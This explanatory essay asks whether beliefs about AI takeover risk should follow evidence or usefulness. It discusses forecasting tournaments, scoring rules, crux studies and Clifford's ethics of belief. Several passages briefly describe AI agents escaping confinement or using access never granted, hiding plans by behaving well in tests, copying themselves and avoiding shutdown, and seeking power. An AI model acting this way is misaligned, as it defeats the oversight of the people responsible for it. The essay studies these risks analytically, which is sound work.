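# Should beliefs about AI takeover risk aim at truth or at usefulness?

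## The question and the terms it needs

An AI takeover is a possible event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not humans go extinct. Researchers, company heads and governments disagree about how likely it is, and nobody can run an experiment to settle the matter. They still have to act on some view of it. This raises the philosophical question of whether people should try to believe what the evidence about takeover supports, even when it is this thin, or adopt whatever attitude does the most good.

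Two hypothetical people, Ruth and Owen, have read the same papers and know the same facts about current AI systems. Ruth tries to estimate the probability of an AI takeover. She thinks there is an 80% chance that someone will build systems capable of taking control this century, a 40% chance that such systems would try, and a 25% chance that the attempt would succeed. She multiplies the three to get 8%, which she considers her honest best guess and is open to revising. Owen replies that the product of three guesses is still a guess. He says that nobody can know the number, so people should ask which outlook would make them careful without making them despair, and adopt it.

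Ruth is invented, but real people do what she does. In the 2023 conference talk *Will AI end everything*, the speaker took an audience in Oakland through the considerations behind a personal estimate and arrived at a number. Listeners mostly said the talk had helped them think about the question for themselves instead of deferring to others. Owen could point out that this is a practical benefit, and that it would be the same whether or not the number was accurate.

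### Takeover, credence and p(doom)

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales describes takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so. It would be a takeover, for example, if the systems that ran a country's banks, power grid and weapons stopped obeying people and spread their control abroad, and nobody could dislodge them. Bales distinguishes this from the danger that a group of people might use AI to seize power over everyone else, and from the danger that AI might make the world so complicated that humans can no longer understand or steer it. He also distinguishes three things that people could lose: freedom from illegitimate control, the capacity to build a decent day-to-day life, and influence over where civilisation goes. Loss of that influence, which he calls disenfranchisement, is the closest of the three to takeover. The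 definition therefore doesn't require extinction, since people could live comfortably for centuries and have no say in anything important.

Bales gives roughly this case for taking the possibility of AI takeover seriously. AI progress may continue or accelerate, since AI tools help engineers build better AI and profits pay for more research. AI systems then become more capable than people in many domains, more numerous, and more deeply embedded in armies and economies. Some pursue goals, and many seek power because money, technology and influence are useful for almost any goal. Engineers do not yet know how to ensure that a system's goals include respect for human flourishing. Bales does not find this case decisive. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some of the steps and partly because he expects people to act to reduce the risk.

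A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Ruth's credence of 0.08 means that she thinks a takeover this century is about as likely as drawing a black ball from a bag of 25 balls, two of which are black.

*P(doom)* is an informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People often quote the figure without saying which outcomes they include, by what date, or whether they are assuming that someone builds very capable AI. So a researcher with a p(doom) of 20% may give takeover only 5% and assign the other 15% to catastrophes that humans cause with AI's help. Public figures have named values from under 1% to over 90%, partly because they are answering different questions.

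### Why nobody can simply check

An insurer can price a driver's risk because it has accident records for thousands of similar drivers. There is no such record for AI takeover. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the substitutes forecasters use, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, are no guide to the chance of losing control of superintelligent AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact, though nobody has ever observed one, because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and have a good model of how size relates to frequency. Forecasters of AI takeover have no comparable model of technology and politics.

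There is also no safe experiment, because a trial in which AI systems really could take over would carry the risk it was supposed to measure. Researchers can test smaller things, such as whether a given model disobeys instructions in a simulation, but inferring the risk of takeover from the results again requires judgement. Feedback is slow too. A forecast about 2100 can't be checked until then, and nobody would be alive to confirm a correct prediction of extinction. Early warning may be poor. Karnofsky (2022), in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, compares the risk to that of a coup, which is hard to observe beforehand because plotters hide their plans. The risk also depends on how people respond to estimates of it. Publishing an estimate of an asteroid's path does not change the path, but laboratories and governments may change course after reading an estimate of takeover risk, as Bales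 expects them to.

### Evidence and benefits

An *epistemic reason* is a consideration that bears on whether a claim is true. If testers found that AI models routinely hid their aims, that would be an epistemic reason to think a takeover more likely. A *practical reason* bears on whether something would be good to do or believe. If a safety researcher works better when she thinks people can still prevent a takeover, that is a practical reason for her to think so. *Against the New Evidentialists* (Rinard 2015) counts moral considerations as practical reasons, along with self-interested ones.

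The two kinds of reason usually recommend the same belief. Reisner (2016) observes in *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief* that people who rely on their beliefs to avoid walking into walls generally do better if those beliefs are true. But the two kinds of reason can conflict, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010). A parent smells something suspicious in the house, and the parent's teenage son blames incense. The smell is some evidence that the son is using drugs. The parent also knows that believing this would damage their relationship, but that damage is not evidence about whether he is using drugs.

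Writers on AI often give epistemic and practical reasons together. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) makes the epistemic complaint that there is only flimsy evidence for a path to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work). He also gives a practical warning that belief in such a path leads people to trust brittle systems with authority those systems should not have. This warning could be right even if he has misjudged the evidence, because a true belief can have bad effects.

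*Evidentialism* is the view that only evidence can be a reason for or against a belief. To an evidentialist, the fact that the safety researcher works better if she believes a takeover is preventable gives her no reason to believe it. Many evidentialists add that the strength of a belief should be proportional to the strength of the evidence, and this is the version that applies to credences. Some form of evidentialism is by far the most common position among philosophers, according to the Stanford entry, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as the commonsense account of justified belief.

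*Pragmatism about reasons* is the view that the benefits of holding a belief can be genuine reasons to hold it. Rinard's example is a patient with a dangerous illness whose chance of recovery is about 20% if she believes she will survive and about 5% if she does not. A pragmatist says this difference gives her a good reason to believe she will survive. The dispute is old, and Pascal and William James are the famous names on the side that permits such beliefs. A pragmatist need not ignore evidence and usually has good practical reasons to follow it.

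Evidentialism also differs from the rule that one should believe whatever is true. Reisner imagines a farmer in Saskatchewan who credits his wheat crop to soil, climate and care, when undetectable aliens are managing the growth in one of his fields. The farmer's belief about that field is false, but an evidentialist can still say that he believes what he ought to, given everything he could have found out. So aiming at truth about takeover means following the evidence towards the truth as well as one can. A takeover would not by itself show that Ruth's 8% estimate was unreasonable.

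On this view, Owen has treated two claims as one. The first, that nobody can know the number, is about the evidence. An evidentialist may well agree with it, conclude that the evidence supports only a wide range of credences, and stop there. The second, that people should therefore choose an outlook by its effects, goes further and needs an argument.

### Three things people call pragmatic

Owen's proposal is also unclear. A *pragmatic stance* is an attitude to a question that someone chooses for its practical effects, and the term covers three different things.

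Owen might mean believing something for its benefits. Suppose the evidence, as far as he can judge, supports a credence of 10%, but any credence above 2% keeps him awake and ruins his work. So he tries to lower his credence, perhaps by reading only optimists and avoiding his more pessimistic friends. If this succeeds, he really will think takeover is less likely, but for reasons unrelated to how likely it is.

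He might mean acting on an assumption. A security team at an AI company could plan as though the model it guards were trying to escape, and design its access controls and logs accordingly, even if every member put the chance of that at 3%. Philosophers call this *acceptance*, which means treating a claim as true when planning, whether or not one believes it.

Or he might mean following a rule that needs no estimate, such as "Never give an AI system a power that people cannot take back." People can follow this rule whether they think the chance of takeover is 1% or 50%, or have never tried to estimate it.

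Only believing something for its benefits competes directly with believing what the evidence supports. A person cannot have two different overall credences in the same claim, so if the evidence supports 10% and Owen has talked himself down to 2%, he has put usefulness ahead of truth. The security team, by contrast, can build its locks while still believing the risk is 3%, and if new evidence raises that to 6%, it can record the change without first abandoning the plan. Ruth could likewise adopt Owen's rule and still hold her 8%. A rough test is to ask people privately for their odds when only accuracy matters. The security team will say 3%, and Owen will sincerely say 2% if he has succeeded in changing his belief.

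This is why a strict evidentialist need not object to assumptions and rules. The Stanford entry notes that a person may demand evidence for every belief and still allow other grounds for acceptance, which, unlike belief, is usually defined as voluntary. Many people who want to be "pragmatic" about p(doom) are asking for a planning assumption or a sensible rule, so they don't disagree with Ruth.

Truth and usefulness still compete in some indirect ways. Someone has to choose the assumption or the rule, and it would be strange for them to spend a security budget on preventing escape if they were certain that no model could escape. People who plan every day as though something were true may also end up believing it.

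### One person's belief and a government's

Ruth can base her 8% on a hunch she cannot fully explain, and if she changes career because of it, she bears most of the consequences. A government that restricts the open release of AI models because its advisers estimated 8% burdens companies and users who may think the true figure is close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing about existential risk from AI in general, base much of their case on this difference. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work, and they accept that companies and other private decision makers may find them helpful. On public policy, they argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a policymaker who acts on a forecaster's probability must be able to explain it to the public.

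The boundary is less clear than this suggests. A company that trains the most capable models is a private decision maker, but if takeover is a real danger, the company is taking a risk with everyone's future, including people who never agreed to it. A government's decision not to restrict anything also distributes risk, and citizens might reasonably want that decision explained too.

Believing something for its benefits is an idea that fits governments badly, because a government has no single mind to adopt the belief or to gain personal benefits from it, such as better sleep. The nearest equivalent is for officials to announce a probability because of its effect on the public, which is deception if they do not believe it themselves. The standards for official beliefs are also higher. Even moderate evidentialists, who would let someone believe on slim evidence that there is still milk in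 the fridge, may hold a health official to strict standards when she judges a drug trial, because her judgment affects other people.

Assumptions and rules suit public bodies much better, since people with very different credences can agree to them. Salvaggio describes something like this in AI policy circles, where a shared vocabulary of "safety" and "responsibility" lets believers and sceptics work together on the same measures. He regards this as a trap because, in his account, people who took artificial general intelligence to be inevitable shaped that vocabulary, so sceptics who adopt it concede more than they realise. If he is right, a stance meant to work whatever one believes can still favour one side's beliefs.

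Practical considerations might bear on beliefs about takeover in several ways, and a person can accept some of them and reject others. Most allow practical considerations more influence when the evidence is less conclusive, so that influence depends largely on how far anyone can check a figure like Ruth's.

- An accurate estimate may lead to better decisions, in which case usefulness itself gives people a reason to pursue the truth.
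- The comfort or motivation that a belief brings might count as a reason to hold it.
- High stakes might raise the amount of evidence that a person needs before she may believe, or publicly assert, that a takeover will or will not happen.
- A belief about takeover might alter the chance of takeover, for instance if people who think disaster is inevitable stop trying to prevent it.
- Good planning might call for an assumption that the planner does not believe.
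- A government might look for policies that do acceptably well across a wide range of possible risk levels, and leave the probability unsettled.

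## How far an estimate of takeover risk can be checked

Suppose a sceptic asks Ruth why anyone should accept her 8%. She could count how many similar cases in the past ended badly. She could derive the figure from a theory that has predicted other things well. Or she could admit that she can't fully explain it and appeal to her record as a forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that these are the only known ways to convince a sceptic and that none works for existential risk from AI. They write mostly about extinction, but they count losing control of very capable AI among the central unknowns, so their argument also covers Ruth's figure.

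### Past cases and theories

A *reference class* is a set of past events that a forecaster considers similar enough to a future event to estimate its probability from their frequency. Choosing one always takes some judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by about 20% depending on which past data an insurer uses, which insurers can tolerate. The choice is more open to argument for political events. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom they quote, points out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. A forecaster could start from the frequency of any of these.

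Tetlock studies *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on geopolitical events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that superforecasters' methods work in geopolitics. They also accept that an AI catastrophe differs from a Greek exit only in degree, but they think the difference is too great for any past event to help estimate its probability.

They think theory does no better. Several forecasters have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, and then assuming a figure for the brain. Both assumptions are shaky. Even if both were right, the result would be an estimate of when capable AI might arrive, not of whether people could control it.

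### Track records and very small probabilities

The remaining option is to check Ruth's record, which forecasters do with scoring rules. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happened scores 0.04, and lower is better. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores about −0.22, and closer to zero is better. Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating their real credence.

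Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that these scores barely measure how well someone forecasts rare events. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts an examiner would need to have a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G.

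G's floor is ε, here 0.01. The forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those events, F's expected advantage is roughly proportional to ε under the logarithmic score and to ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the advantage is therefore on the order of ε² (0.0001) under the logarithmic score and ε³ (0.000001) under the Brier score. Chance affects scores much more. They vary from event to event with a variance of about 0.1, so an average over N events has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N). F's advantage is detectable only if this standard deviation is well below it, which takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. For ε = 0.01, that is a hundred million and a trillion forecasts, respectively.

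Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates small risks. The huge number of questions required depends on F and G answering different ones. If they answer the same questions, they get identical scores on 99 in 100, and most of the luck cancels out. The examiner then needs roughly 100,000 questions under either score. Only about 1,000 of those concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the examiner could ask just those. Detection is easier still if G is badly wrong. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if G were right, the chance of that would be only 5%.

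People can catch a forecaster who exaggerates if they know the outcomes of a few hundred comparable rare events. They have no such events for AI takeover, so the objection about track records ultimately rests on the missing reference class. A forecaster may have an excellent record on elections and bank failures, but nobody knows whether that skill carries over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score treats the two kinds of error very differently. A forecaster who gives 0 to something that then happens receives an infinitely bad score, so they expect unsure forecasters to lean towards the top of their range. They specify in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean of one's range. If Ruth thought the risk was equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 20%, the mean would be 7%, well above the median of 1%. Reporting 7% probably wouldn't count as inflation, though. If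 someone draws a ball from one of three bags without knowing which bag it is, their chance of drawing black is the average of the chances for the three bags, and Ruth's credence in a takeover should work in the same way.

### The tournament of 2022

The best-known attempt to get careful estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call it the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind. A few months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), two of whom were among the researchers behind it, warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

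The organisers recruited 169 people, who were either superforecasters or experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. The organisers gave prizes for persuasive reasoning. For questions about the years after 2030, they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predicted the answers of the other superforecasters and experts and were scored on the accuracy of those predictions. The idea is that someone who expects others to think hard can best predict their answers by thinking hard too.

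"Extinction" meant that AI had caused the human population to fall below 5,000, and "catastrophe" that it had killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These were the median forecasts, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| AI causes... | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
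| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Individual estimates differed much more than the medians did. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters, the upper quartile was 1% and the lower quartile was too close to zero to see on a graph. An AI expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower quartile therefore differed by a factor of at least 100, even after months in which they had good reason to learn from each other.

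None of these figures is an estimate of takeover. If AI systems ruled over eight billion comfortable people, that would count as neither extinction nor catastrophe. Some participants thought extinction unlikely because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. This is a sensible point about extinction, but it has little bearing on whether AI could take control.

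Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the same of even the most active participants, who could earn money by persuading others. Discussion would probably have narrowed the gap more if the disagreement came mainly from facts that only one side had.

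Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts, doesn't clearly show whose estimates to trust. The best fifth of scorers gave lower estimates of extinction by 2100, with medians of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, though the second figure comes from only five people. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may simply have known each other's opinions.

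Wording also affected people's answers, at least outside the tournament. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement said that in a public survey about extinction, people who answered in odds gave risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee guessed that it would be smaller among experts with settled views and superforecasters used to probabilities, but nobody in the exchange could say how much smaller.

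### Looking for the questions that divide people

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a narrower approach, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts in relevant fields who were concerned about it. It asked them to spend eight weeks looking for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by about 2030 and would change someone's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so this estimate is also only an indirect measure of takeover risk.

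The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so the gap is probably not due to simple misunderstanding. Some of the movement was unrelated to the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

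One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. This is an average over both possible answers, and one could matter much more than the other. In the researchers' example, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks some crux has a 20% chance of turning out positive. If it does, her estimate will more than triple to 3.37%, still far below 20%, and if not, it will drop to 0.41%. The researchers point out that people who knew of a question likely to settle their dispute would already disagree less.

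Surprisingly, both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans by 2100 at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Sceptics gave this a 90% chance and concerned participants 88%. The groups disagreed about how long AI would then take to far exceed people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. But they gave similar chances of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, 40% among concerned participants and 30% among sceptics. Many sceptics also found their own forecasts of existential catastrophe worryingly high, and one said that a 1% risk is high.

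These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. Each group was choosing a reference class, and after eight weeks of discussion they had not agreed on how to decide between the two. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

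*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar pattern in public debate. The study used several language models to extract the premises behind opinions about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, and two people checked the results for 30 of the speakers. People who disagreed about existential risk differed about what causes what and what will happen, but rarely about current facts. In one comparison, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed on the present state of the technology, and both regarded extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expected gradual progress with countermeasures at each stage, while Yampolskiy expected that a single failure could be final. The podcast's guests are not a random sample, and the reasons they give on air may not be the reasons they hold their beliefs. Even so, the study gives some reason to doubt that more facts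 about present systems will settle the disagreement, unless those facts also test a view about causes.

### Whether short-run accuracy helps

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the organisers could check whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks, none of them statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. As individuals, neither group beat the two very simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

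Superforecasters did worse on the AI questions. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in green technology, so superforecasters did not underestimate every kind of change.

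This supports only part of the case for worry, the part about the pace of progress. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 there would be AI able to substitute fully for human labour or to transform the economy to a similar extent. Among those who answered, this assumption raised the median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for experts. If the median is a guide, a superforecaster who gave up every doubt about the pace of progress would still put the risk at about 1%. The rest of the disagreement is about what such systems would do and how people would respond, which a maths competition doesn't test.

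More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. The results may show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years tend towards one view of long-run risk. For now, short-run accuracy barely helps us choose between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

### Models simple enough to solve

Without past cases to count, someone might hope to build a simplified model of an AI system and its surroundings and prove what happens in it. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what such a model would need to contain to be useful. They explain their method with a dispute about a rocket. Alice is sure her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it points at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model for settling their dispute can be crude in many ways, but it has to include the Moon's motion,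 because a model with a stationary Moon would always favor Alice without testing Bob's objection.

They then take the argument that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction:

1. People will specify an AI's goals imperfectly, because ideas like "happy" or "human" are hard to define in physical terms.
2. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to take its surroundings apart for resources.
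3. People depend on those surroundings and would object, so extreme disruption would kill them, either as a side effect or because the AI wanted them out of the way.
4. Restrictions will fail against a powerful enough AI. It can work through people, build copies or tools, tamper with whatever restrains it, or do something its designers never thought of.

Testing each step of the argument places a requirement on the model. A model in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" can't test the first step, because its designer has already defined help and harm, which is very hard according to the argument. The AI must be able to dismantle almost any part of the modelled world, and some outcome in that world must represent human extinction. To test the fourth step, the model needs at least one of the escape routes, such as restraints that are objects within the AI's reach. The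 designers must also have tried to make the model resemble reality. If they want proofs, experts must be able to find the AI's best strategy and show that it is the best.

Every feature that makes a model relevant to takeover risk seems to make it harder to solve, so a model simple enough for proofs may leave out what the danger depends on. Mathematicians can solve some versions of poker, for example, but poker contains nothing for a player to dismantle. The real world meets all the other requirements, but nobody can solve it. The alternative is to experiment on more and more powerful AI, which is dangerous. These difficulties have led to the suggestion that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk of extinction from AI, even if it is real, or to rule it out if it is not.

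This is a reason to distrust simple models, whether they show safety or disaster. It is weak evidence if an AI does no harm in a toy world where harm is barely possible, or if disaster follows in a toy world built to produce it. But the authors say only that it seems possible that every adequate model would be too complex. They have not proved it, and they take no position on whether the extinction claim is true. That claim also concerns AI with unlimited power to pursue a goal, which may never exist. The authors leave open the possibility of dividing the question into independent parts and studying each with a model of manageable size.

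### Splitting the claim into steps

Every event is unique in some way, and forecasters predict unique events all the time. People sometimes raise this point against Narayanan and Kapoor, who largely agree with it. They object that forecasts of AI takeover in particular lack support, and they allow that better evidence could change this. They welcome forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark performance or effects on employment, because a forecaster can build up a record on those.

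Takeover would require several things to happen, and some of them are much easier to investigate than the whole. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided one well-known estimate into such steps. According to Hadshar's summary, he gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically. He then gave 80% to strong incentives to build and deploy it, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive enough to deploy, and 65% to some of the deployed systems seeking power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the chance of all four, about 14%. His estimate for a full existential catastrophe was 5%.

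The three factors in Ruth's estimate differ a good deal in how far anyone can test them. Her first, the 80% chance that someone builds systems capable of taking control, is the easiest to study. She can reasonably count it as evidence that progress since 2022 has been faster than most of the tournament's forecasters expected, but this evidence is incomplete because AI can pass exams long before it can run a supply chain. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about a Metaculus forecasting question, on which more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. They agreed with the forecast, but only because the fine print defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. They think such results are weak evidence that AI can replace workers, let alone take control.

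Tests of present models and incidents with AI agents matter most for Ruth's second factor, the 40% chance that such systems would try to take over. An *agent* here is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. If an agent leaves the environment its operators confined it to, or uses access that nobody gave it, that shows sceptics that instructions and barriers can fail. It would still be a long way from an attempt at takeover, because the agent may break rules only to finish its task and stop when the task ends. To show a tendency to seek lasting control, investigators would need to find something like the same aim across different tasks, or efforts to keep power that the task did not require. If Karnofsky is right to compare takeover to a coup, a system planning a takeover would behave well in tests, so clean results should lower Ruth's estimate less than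 bad ones raise it.

Almost nothing tests the third factor, the 25% chance that an attempt would succeed. Success would depend on how strong the systems were, how quickly people noticed, whether governments and companies cooperated, and whether other AI systems helped to stop it. When engineers contain an agent that has escaped its limits, they show that people can contain an agent of that strength. A test of a single model can't show how countries would respond to a much more capable system.

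Better evidence on some steps can give good reason to revise an estimate of takeover risk without narrowing it much, because the steps are multiplied together and another may still be very uncertain. Suppose new evidence persuades Ruth to raise her second factor from 40% to 60%, which moves her total from 8% to 12%. If she admits that anything from 1% to 50% seems defensible for the third factor, her total could still lie anywhere between about 0.5% and 24%.

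### Pressures on the estimates

When facts constrain an estimate this little, other influences can shape it. Narayanan and Kapoor think these influences mostly push estimates up. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they naturally think the change could be terrible. Within the AI safety community, they say, a high p(doom) has become a way of showing commitment. They suspect something similar of forecasters, many of whom have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Concern about AI is common in that movement.

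The tournament's figures give this some support. According to passages of the full report that readers quoted under its announcement, about 42% of experts across all subjects had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The AI experts' 3% may therefore come from a group unusually willing to spend months thinking about the end of the world. The follow-up study is no guide to expert opinion on this point, because the organisers chose people who disagreed and found the concerned ones through the effective altruism community and the study's funder, Open Philanthropy.

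There are also pressures to underestimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might do this, but set the matter aside because they think people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. Someone who only wants an accurate estimate has to consider pressures in both directions, whoever carries that burden. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses an obvious reason forecasters might guess too low, which is that nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The tournament's organisers tried to deal with this by paying mostly for other things, such as persuasive arguments and good predictions of what other people would say.

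Financial interests outside the tournament are a bigger worry. AI companies, their investors and any employees who own shares stand to lose money if high estimates lead to delays or strict rules. This can lower their estimates even if they aren't lying. An engineer with a mortgage and a product to finish has an incentive not to look for arguments that the product might one day endanger everyone, and to find the ones she hears unconvincing. But commercial interests can also favour high estimates, because talk of dangerous power can make a product sound impressive.

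Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 people with a background in AI, and the results fit several of these explanations. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, while academics gave 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The least concerned people also knew least about ideas from safety research, such as *instrumental convergence*, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. Field suggests that unfamiliarity helps to explain the lack of concern, but it could as easily be that people who aren't worried see no reason to read about the subject. Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, so the survey is weak evidence that commercial interest makes much difference.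 Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and the sample included roughly 10 safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

If someone has a motive to give a low estimate, that is a reason to trust the estimate less, but not a reason to think the risk is high. Likewise, a safety researcher's high estimate is less trustworthy if all their friends have a p(doom) above 20%, but this doesn't suggest that the risk is low. Combining many forecasts only partly solves this problem, because a mistake that most forecasters share stays in the median. On the questions that had resolved by 2025, the tournament's median forecasts were clearly more accurate than the typical participant's, because people's separate mistakes tended to cancel.

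The follow-up study found a related difficulty. For both sceptics and concerned participants, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think the most likely reason is that when people you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something. But those people may also be responding to changes in their own peers' views.

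## What an accurate estimate is worth

Nobody can check an estimate of takeover risk closely, but a person can still form one honestly or dishonestly. The English mathematician William Clifford (1877) thought the difference was a moral one. *The Ethics of Belief* describes a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that was never very sturdy and has often needed repairs. His doubts about the ship make him unhappy because a proper overhaul would be expensive. So he reminds himself that it has survived many storms, trusts Providence to protect the families on board, and stops suspecting the builders. He sincerely believes the ship is safe by the time it sails, but it sinks, and he collects the insurance.

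Clifford holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he reached that belief by stifling his doubts when he should have investigated. Clifford then supposes that the ship arrives safely and makes many more voyages. He thinks the owner would be just as guilty, though nobody would have found him out, because he had the same poor grounds for his belief when the ship left port.

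A similar case could arise at an AI company. An executive is about to release a model that some testers worry might resist being shut down, and a delay would let a competitor go first. He tells himself that the last five models caused no disaster and that testers always worry, and after a few days he is sincerely confident. Clifford would blame him even if the model behaved perfectly for years. The earlier models' record is some evidence, as the ship's past voyages were, and an honest investigator would count it. The executive went wrong by using it to avoid looking at the rest of the evidence.

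Clifford's rule applies equally to people who raise alarms. In his second example, campaigners on an island publicly accuse the followers of a religion of stealing children from their families. A commission finds that the accused are innocent and that the campaigners could easily have discovered this. Clifford says the campaigners would have been just as much at fault if the accusations had turned out to be true. Someone who announces that an AI takeover is nearly certain without having read any of the replies is at fault for the same reason.

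Clifford partly agrees with the objection that the shipowner's mistake was sending out the ship, whatever he believed. He thinks even an owner who is certain of his ship should have her examined, but that someone already convinced can't investigate fairly. Basu (2023), in a survey chapter also called *The Ethics of Belief*, points out how closely Clifford ties belief to action. A person who believes there is milk in the fridge will go there when they need some, and a belief with no use today may guide a decision next year. Clifford adds that people pass their beliefs on, and that anyone who believes things for comfort gets worse at weighing evidence and teaches others to tell them what they want to hear. He concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

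Clifford also says that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief. Acting can produce the evidence they lack. So Ruth can support precautions because of her 8% estimate without believing either that a takeover will happen or that it won't. Clifford says that people who say they are too busy to study a question should have no time to believe anything about it either, though they too can act on probabilities.

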